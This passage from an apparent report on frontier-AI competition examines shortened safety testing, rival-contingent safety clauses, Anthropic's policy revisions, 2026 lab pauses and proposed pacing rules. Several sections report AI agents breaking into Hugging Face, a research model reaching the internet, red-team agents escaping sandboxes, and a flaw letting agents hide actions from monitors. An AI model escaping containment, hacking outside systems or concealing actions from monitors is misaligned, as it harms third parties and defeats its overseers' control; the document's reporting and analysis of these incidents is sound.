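Decisiveness is harder to measure. Leads that last seven weeks evidently don't shut rivals out, and second place can be valuable. Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation in a year when OpenAI's models usually had the top score. But a valuation reflects investors' expectations of future profits and doesn't show how customers divide their spending between the leader and its rivals.

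*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumed that each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by about 1.08. A lab five months behind a single rival would then still have a 41 per cent chance of winning. If the real prize goes to whoever first automates AI research, a lead could matter much more than it does in selling chatbots, and evidence from today's market would be little help in estimating how much.

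Since 2023, the number of serious competitors has grown and the gap between the leading developers has narrowed. Most of the race models predict less caution under those conditions, although in Polborn's model extra rivals can make each developer more careful.

### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Several outlets repeated the story, all relying on the same investigation. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says the investigation drew on eight people familiar with the tests, who also described fewer resources and less thorough work. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that GPT-4's testers had six months, while some testers in 2025 had less than a week. One current tester called the change reckless.

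OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework, which relies on automated tests before each release and adds slower expert studies when the results warrant them. Automation could explain part of the cut, but not the testers' complaint that the work had become less thorough.

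A year earlier, in July 2024, the *Washington Post* had similarly reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Jan Leike, who had led its alignment research, had left that May. He said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

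The comparison with GPT-4 is harsh in one respect, because it doesn't account for the size of each release. GPT-4 was a large step up from earlier models, and OpenAI released it when no rival was close. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5 and five successors, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, four to 14 weeks apart. Together the successors raised the score by less than 9 points. Six small releases tested for a month each get as much testing in total as one large release tested for six months. A fair measure would be the amount of testing done for each new dangerous capability, but OpenAI doesn't publish that figure.

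Frequent releases are a problem even for a lab that tests as much as before, because some safety questions take months to answer. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people with biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A lab in that position can wait for the results or release without them, and it has more to lose by waiting when a rival is a week behind.

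Anthropic has also relaxed some of its own rules. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer had to be protected from theft by employees with wide access to its systems. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting round a public model's safeguards, and that theft by an insider would hardly affect this danger. That may be right, but the timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic changed the rule to suit the launch.

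Other labs have been late to publish model cards, which are short accounts of a model's tests and limits. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in a version it regarded as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a model card until August. Grok 4 had the same score on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o3, so xAI's delay came when it had nearly caught up with the leading labs. The delays don't prove that either lab skipped tests, but they meant that people used the models for weeks before outsiders could check.

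### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also written down what they will do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with a Critical one needs them during development as well. But if another lab develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

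- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other lab's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a dangerous model at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by going lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. The third condition therefore stops two labs that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other. A lab with no such clause could still keep lowering its safeguards, which would allow the others to lower theirs each time.

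The first condition is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives anyone the same help with a weapon, OpenAI's safeguards no longer prevent much, because an attacker can use the rival's model instead. As in Polborn's model, catching up with the most reckless developer then adds no danger. But if a model might escape its developer's control, each careless lab adds its own risk, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify weaker safeguards.

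OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a way to respond to changes among frontier developers. Goldman and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same revision removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the critical risks. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. The revision was not simply a retreat, because it also gave AI systems that improve themselves a category of their own.

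Anthropic had a looser version of the same clause. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation, but it didn't promise to stay safer than the rival.

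### Anthropic's condition for delay

Anthropic's main text was much firmer than the footnote. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Under the policy as of May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide, the company would look for equally good temporary measures. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It would also stop training equally capable models until its security was adequate.

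Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system in February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing protections against people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons, which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, which the table takes from the July version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

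| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
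| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model here is one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one whose arrival coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research could plausibly have caused. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delaying a less capable model, however long its lead. For a highly capable model, Anthropic might have to delay even without a lead, if all its rivals were demonstrably safe. Press reports that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead were therefore slightly wrong on both points. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

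The first situation resembles the 2013 model with known capabilities. In that model, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead, whereas Anthropic's commitment takes effect only once the lead is "significant". If that meant three months, a lab two months ahead would have no duty to wait, while a lab five months ahead would have to meet the full standard. The policy also keeps a minimum level of protection even when rivals are tied, which the 2013 model doesn't predict.

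A lab could also end this kind of delay without having solved the safety problem. If it stops with a five-month lead and its rivals keep moving, its lead will shrink to three months after two months, and under the same three-month definition it could then resume. No model since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for more than about three months, so a promise that depends on a significant lead would have meant much more in 2023 than it does now. Anthropic doesn't define "significant" and makes the judgement itself.

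The second situation is a conditional promise of the sort that can work in a coordination game. A single lab that refuses to publish evidence releases Anthropic from this commitment, so the commitment is less likely to hold when there are more rivals. If each rival had an independent 80 per cent chance of proving that its system was safe, one rival would do so 80 per cent of the time, but all of three rivals only 51 per cent and all of eight only 17 per cent.

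Anthropic says it made the change partly because it found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. It also says that governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it expected to need. It cites a RAND report that concluded that security against the most capable states is not currently possible. Its policy also contains, almost word for word, the race models' argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not yet happened, but that it wants to be prepared.

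Anthropic was blunter with the press, telling *Business Insider* that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a widely read commentary by thezvi, says it is oversimplified but not wrong to conclude that competitive pressure led Anthropic to weaken its commitments. It also reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now expect little from any lab's promises.

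This is the clearest case of a frontier lab citing its rivals as a reason to promise less. But a company that wants more commercial freedom also has an interest in blaming rivals and governments for its decision. The change weakened a promise, and Anthropic is not yet known to have reduced its safety work. It had met the old requirements at a cost it considered reasonable, and it withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which it expected to fail to meet them.

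The new policy makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others are already creating the danger, it must publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards and how this affected its decision. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the published assessment.

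### Where safety work has grown

Competition may have spread good practice as well as bad. Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic began screening users' questions to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for help with biological and chemical weapons. Some other companies have since added similar filters, but they had their own concerns about weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of this they would have done anyway.

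Labs also publish more than they used to. Anthropic's 2024 report on the Claude 3 models was about 40 pages long, and its system card for Claude Opus 4 a year later was about 120. Since February 2026 it has promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which it shares in full with at least 200 employees. An outside expert must review the report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, outside review is voluntary. Page counts are a poor measure of care, since newer models can do more and so need more explanation, but longer documents give critics more to check.

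OpenAI tightened its security in 2026 as its models became better at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, encrypted model weights and new monitoring for Astra, a model OpenAI thought might reach its Critical level for cyber capabilities. The company stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model's hacking abilities before release.

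In July a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began to rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff couldn't proceed with their work until it met the new standard, however long that took.

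By November, each OpenAI model had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to employee use, and another before it reached the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes training without live internet access and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, mentions a "control room" that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

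These are the companies' own descriptions, and companies have an interest in sounding careful after an accident. Still, the descriptions are hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI added costly safety steps in a year when Anthropic was about a week behind it. In the 2013 model, a leader in that position would do very little safety work. A serious incident may have made OpenAI think it had more to lose, and in the race models a greater fear of disaster can outweigh the effect of a closer rival.

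Independent ratings also rose, from a low start. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade the main developers. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic went from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. The panel changed its criteria between editions, which may explain part of the rise. No company received more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans, and losing that control is the danger most race models are about.

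Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the best grades and were also the three strongest companies on Epoch AI's index in June 2026. The others, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, received grades in the D range. This fits the version of the 2013 model in which each team knows only its own capability and weaker teams take more risks. But the top three are also under more public scrutiny than most of the others and have had large safety teams for longer, so their better grades may not be due to their lead in capability.

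### Why the record can't isolate competition

To measure how competition has affected safety work, we would need to know what the same labs would have done with fewer rivals. That is hard to estimate because much else has changed since 2023. Models have become far more capable, which gives labs more risks to test for. Revenue and staff have also grown, so a lab can do more safety work in total while spending a smaller share of its budget on it. For example, if a lab's safety staff tripled while its total staff grew fivefold, it would have more safety researchers, but they would make up a smaller share of the company.

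The difference matters for comparing labs with Gan's model, which concerns the shares of computing power that go to safety and to capability research. No lab in this record publishes either share for each of its models over time. Testing days, page counts and grades are indirect signs, and they can move in opposite directions. For example, a lab that automates its tests may learn more in a week than it once did in a month.

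Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists partly to meet such requirements, and OpenAI keeps it separate from the practices it follows voluntarily. Some of the growth in safety documents since 2025 is therefore due to legal compliance, which may make the pressure of competition harder to see.

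Causation may also run the other way. A lab that cuts its testing from months to days can release models more often, which makes the lead change more often. Less testing could then be part of the reason labs hold the lead so briefly. The three measures of competition have also moved together, with more labs, closer leaders and a prize that looks bigger. Even if competition had clearly reduced safety work, a regulator couldn't tell from this record whether to limit the number of labs or reduce the reward for winning.

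Comparing decisions within one lab would give better evidence. Hill and Stein could study haste among biologists because an archive recorded the dates of each project. For AI, a researcher could check whether a lab shortens its tests when a rival unexpectedly releases a stronger model. The 17 changes of lead since 2024 would provide some cases, though in several of them OpenAI overtook its own model. The researcher would need to know when each model was ready to test, when it was released and which tests were run in between. Labs have these records, and a regulator or an outside auditor could ask for them.

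## When a frontier lab slows down, do its rivals follow?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, and both acknowledge that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down. There is little sign so far that one lab's slowdown led another to slow down. Most of these slowdowns followed an accident or came before a risky release, when a lab has its own reasons to be careful. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a lab will slow down alone to reduce a danger it shares with everyone else.

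### The slowdowns of 2026

The table lists the main slowdowns at the two companies. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. Pretraining comes earlier and is the most expensive stage of building a model.

| Date in 2026 | What slowed | Trigger | Length | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's release of Mythos | Anthropic's own decision | About four months | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
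| By 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause |
| 7 August to 1 September | Parts of Astra's development and release | Signs that Astra could hack well-protected systems unaided | 25 days | As above |
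| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November to January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |
| From 30 November | Anthropic's use of new frontier models to improve later ones | Concern about AI that builds its own successors | 14 days per model | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

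The last column can't show whether rivals took advantage of a pause. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 came out two days after OpenAI's September pause began, so Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on it before the pause. Outsiders can't tell whether a rival followed without knowing whether it changed its training, and labs rarely publish that.

### Stopping after an accident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*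 (2026) adds that the largest run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experiments were still paused in September.

The company says the new security standards caused great cost and delay. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

A lab has self-interested reasons to stop after an accident like this. Models that can break out of a test can also damage the lab's own systems, expose it to lawsuits and frighten its customers. Stopping therefore doesn't show whether the lab also weighs the danger to others.

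Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two leading labs as diverging. On 14 August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. This shows that a pause at one lab did not oblige the other to pause, even when the two were almost level, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic left all of its training unchanged. An accident may lead rivals to look for the same flaw in their own systems, much as a firm learns from the other's failed release in the model by Choi and colleagues. Rivals that think their safeguards are adequate have no further reason to stop.

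OpenAI's September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October.

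OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that it was ready to resume training. Earlier in the year, a trial review by METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

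OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on any system it can't safeguard well enough, and cites the August pause as an example. That commitment doesn't mention rivals, but a clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its requirements when another lab is less careful.

### Holding back a risky release

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra, before it was certain how dangerous the model was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks before. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached its Critical level, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It planned to restrict the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

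In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. Because these are different models, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

Anthropic may have given up more by holding back Mythos. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Epoch AI's index would not show a lead held by an unreleased model.

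If Amodei is right, the episode fits both Anthropic's February policy and the version of the 2013 model in which capabilities are known, since each links caution to having a lead. But the only account of the claimed lead comes from Anthropic itself, and Amodei gave it months later.

Delaying a release can also be good business, because it lowers the risk of lawsuits and a public failure. These reasons are weaker for a system that a lab uses only internally, because no customer sees it. Pausing the training of a new model is therefore a better sign of concern about shared danger than delaying a release.

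### Slowing down without an accident

Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining comes closest to a slowdown motivated by a shared danger. Amodei announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports his assurance that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) than it had at the time. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

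The company also moved staff. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were doing the same. In race models, this is a real sacrifice because it takes resources away from speed. However, Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that these will make up some of the lost time. He also says the delay will last longer if security has not improved enough by January.

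The motives were probably mixed. Much of the work protects the model's weights from theft, and a lab has a commercial interest in keeping its most valuable asset from thieves and rivals. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It described a delay of more than a month to prevent theft and listed it among the risks to investors.

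Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and can't check when pretraining begins. It accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. It also points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay, although the company was holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

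Rivals can't check the delay either, which gives them little reason to match it.

Anthropic had made its decision by late October, within four weeks of OpenAI's restart. The timing means one lab could have followed the other, but the only reason Amodei gives is Anthropic's own standard. OpenAI had resumed training by then, so Anthropic's delay didn't extend a shared pause. Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mixes news with mockery, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. As with Claude Opus 5.5, the releases don't show that Google sped up.

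### Why short pauses don't refute the race models

Even a lab that is racing can lose very little from a short pause. In Gan's main scenario, arriving six weeks late would lower one lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 31 per cent. Because the labs in that scenario are already in equilibrium, the benefit of lower risk almost cancels this loss. If one of the three labs slows down slightly, its rivals keep the same pace. Under this model, we would therefore expect brief pauses that no rival matches.

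The loss may be larger in practice, because a small delay can change which company has the best model. At Epoch AI's average pace of 15 points a year, models improve by about 1.7 points in six weeks. In June, Anthropic trailed OpenAI by 0.3 points and led Google by 5.9. A full six-week delay could therefore have moved Anthropic from a tie for first place to second, still ahead of Google.

A delay of many months by a lab with no lead, no recent accident and no legal duty to wait would be stronger evidence against the models. To show that restraint spreads, rivals would have to slow their own training soon afterwards and say why, ideally with confirmation from an outside body. Nothing in the table meets either test.

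Anthropic's 14-day rule is a smaller step but easier to interpret. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models, though it can use the model for safety and security work immediately. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. That process would endanger everyone if it were uncontrolled, and Anthropic gets no obvious commercial benefit from waiting.

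Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it restrains a lab more as the lab's progress speeds up. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build each new model, and each model helps to build the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 per cent. If automation cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle by up to 47 per cent.

That also makes the rule harder for a lab to keep on its own. Over four such cycles, a lab could fall up to eight weeks behind an equal rival that never waits, which is slightly longer than the median model has held the lead since 2024. Fast automation would fit those four cycles into a few months, which is when a lab would most want to abandon the rule. Lotz reports that Anthropic calls the rule experimental, and the company itself decides what counts as safety work.

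### From an essay to an accord

Joint restraint avoids this problem if it holds everyone back equally. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September and argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that such agreement was rare but other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

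Researchers have campaigned for the same thing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fudenberg and Koh. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The tools matter because labs can't enforce a speed limit without measuring how fast each of them is going.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

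- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord carries no penalties. It leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the steps into law, but even then each lab could still choose its own speed.

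The agreement in September was therefore much broader than the commitments that followed. A chief executive can endorse a slower industry without giving anything up, since the endorsement binds nobody until there is a rule. The accord added duties that a company can meet without falling behind a rival. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks after the first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

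In his second essay, Amodei asks the US Congress for binding rules. He wants labs to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, not only before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would audit the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each lab with the same access as employees. A regulator could block training or a release. Congress would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

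A 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen the hypothetical lab's 180-day cycle by up to 33 to 50 per cent. It would make a 30-day cycle up to three or four times as long. Unlike the accord, the wait would directly limit speed, at least for labs that use their own models to do research.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan the same day. It would limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence and require a lab to prove its safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. This resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that a public authority or a shared standard would hold the labs to it. The other plan's waiting period would slow every new generation, even if safety research were well ahead. A threshold would let labs move quickly until they reached it, then stop them until they had proved their safeguards.

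The two plans reflect different views of the danger. Amodei says that the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems, and that good choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without arguing for it. Altman and Brockman are less confident that careful work would be enough. They warn that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

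Both companies want rules partly because of competition. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that firms that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. OpenAI says its own September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to the article. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure every lab complies. The companies also face pressure from their own employees. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Most race models leave out this internal pressure because they treat each developer as a single player.

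An American law would not bind Chinese labs, which Amodei puts 6 to 12 months behind in most cases. If every 90-day wait delayed an American model by the full 90 days and Chinese labs kept their pace, that lead would be gone after two to four generations of models. The estimate is crude, because Chinese labs might also slow down if they learn from American models, and a wait would delay only part of the research. Still, it suggests that a national limit on the pace of development could last only a limited time without an international agreement.

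### Do common rules protect the biggest labs?

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that big labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

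The arithmetic supports him when a rule costs every firm the same amount. A $20 million-a-year audit system would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a firm that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

An exemption for smaller models would remove much of this burden. Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects even to rules that apply only to frontier labs. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the established labs would write the rules and then keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could shut it down.

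Sacks's objection applies much better to audits than to waiting periods. A waiting period that covers only frontier models delays the leaders and gives followers a chance to catch up, and it would not protect an established lab from a start-up with a good but less advanced model. But it would reduce the leaders' risk of sudden defeat, because a newcomer that reached the frontier could not race past them.

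Labs would naturally benefit from a rule that makes everyone safer. In Gan's model, each lab gains from a common rule only because a catastrophe becomes less likely. The model has no prices or customers, so it can't show whether labs would also use a slower race to charge more. The labs' self-interest doesn't settle whether a rule is good, but it is a reason for someone other than the labs to write it.

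If rules did reduce the number of frontier labs, the effect on safety would be uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect firms to be more careful when there are fewer of them, but in Polborn's model, having two firms can be more dangerous than having any other number. The complaint about incumbents is therefore mainly about market power and who gets to build AI.

### What competition law allows

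An agreement between rivals to slow down may be illegal. American competition law bans some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices, because they nearly always hurt customers. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. A pact to slow research could hurt customers by delaying better models.

Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to work on technical standards. A safety standard that happens to slow development might therefore be treated more leniently than a bare promise to release fewer models. Gan's model gives some support for treating agreements on research pace differently from those on prices or output, but Gan says it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

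Under a common rule, labs would spend less computing power on research and more on serving customers. Existing customers might get better service for a while, though they would wait longer for stronger models.

Even the accord, whose commitments cover safety controls and not speed, may raise legal questions. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's concern that regular meetings between competitors to set standards could attract antitrust scrutiny.

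A lab that decides on its own to slow down has made no agreement, and its rivals are free to do the same. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model can work this way, with each firm watching the other and responding. The legal risk grows when companies exchange promises, such as an offer to pause if a competitor pauses too, but those promises would do the most to reassure each side in a coordination game. A law that requires every lab to wait avoids this risk, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another.
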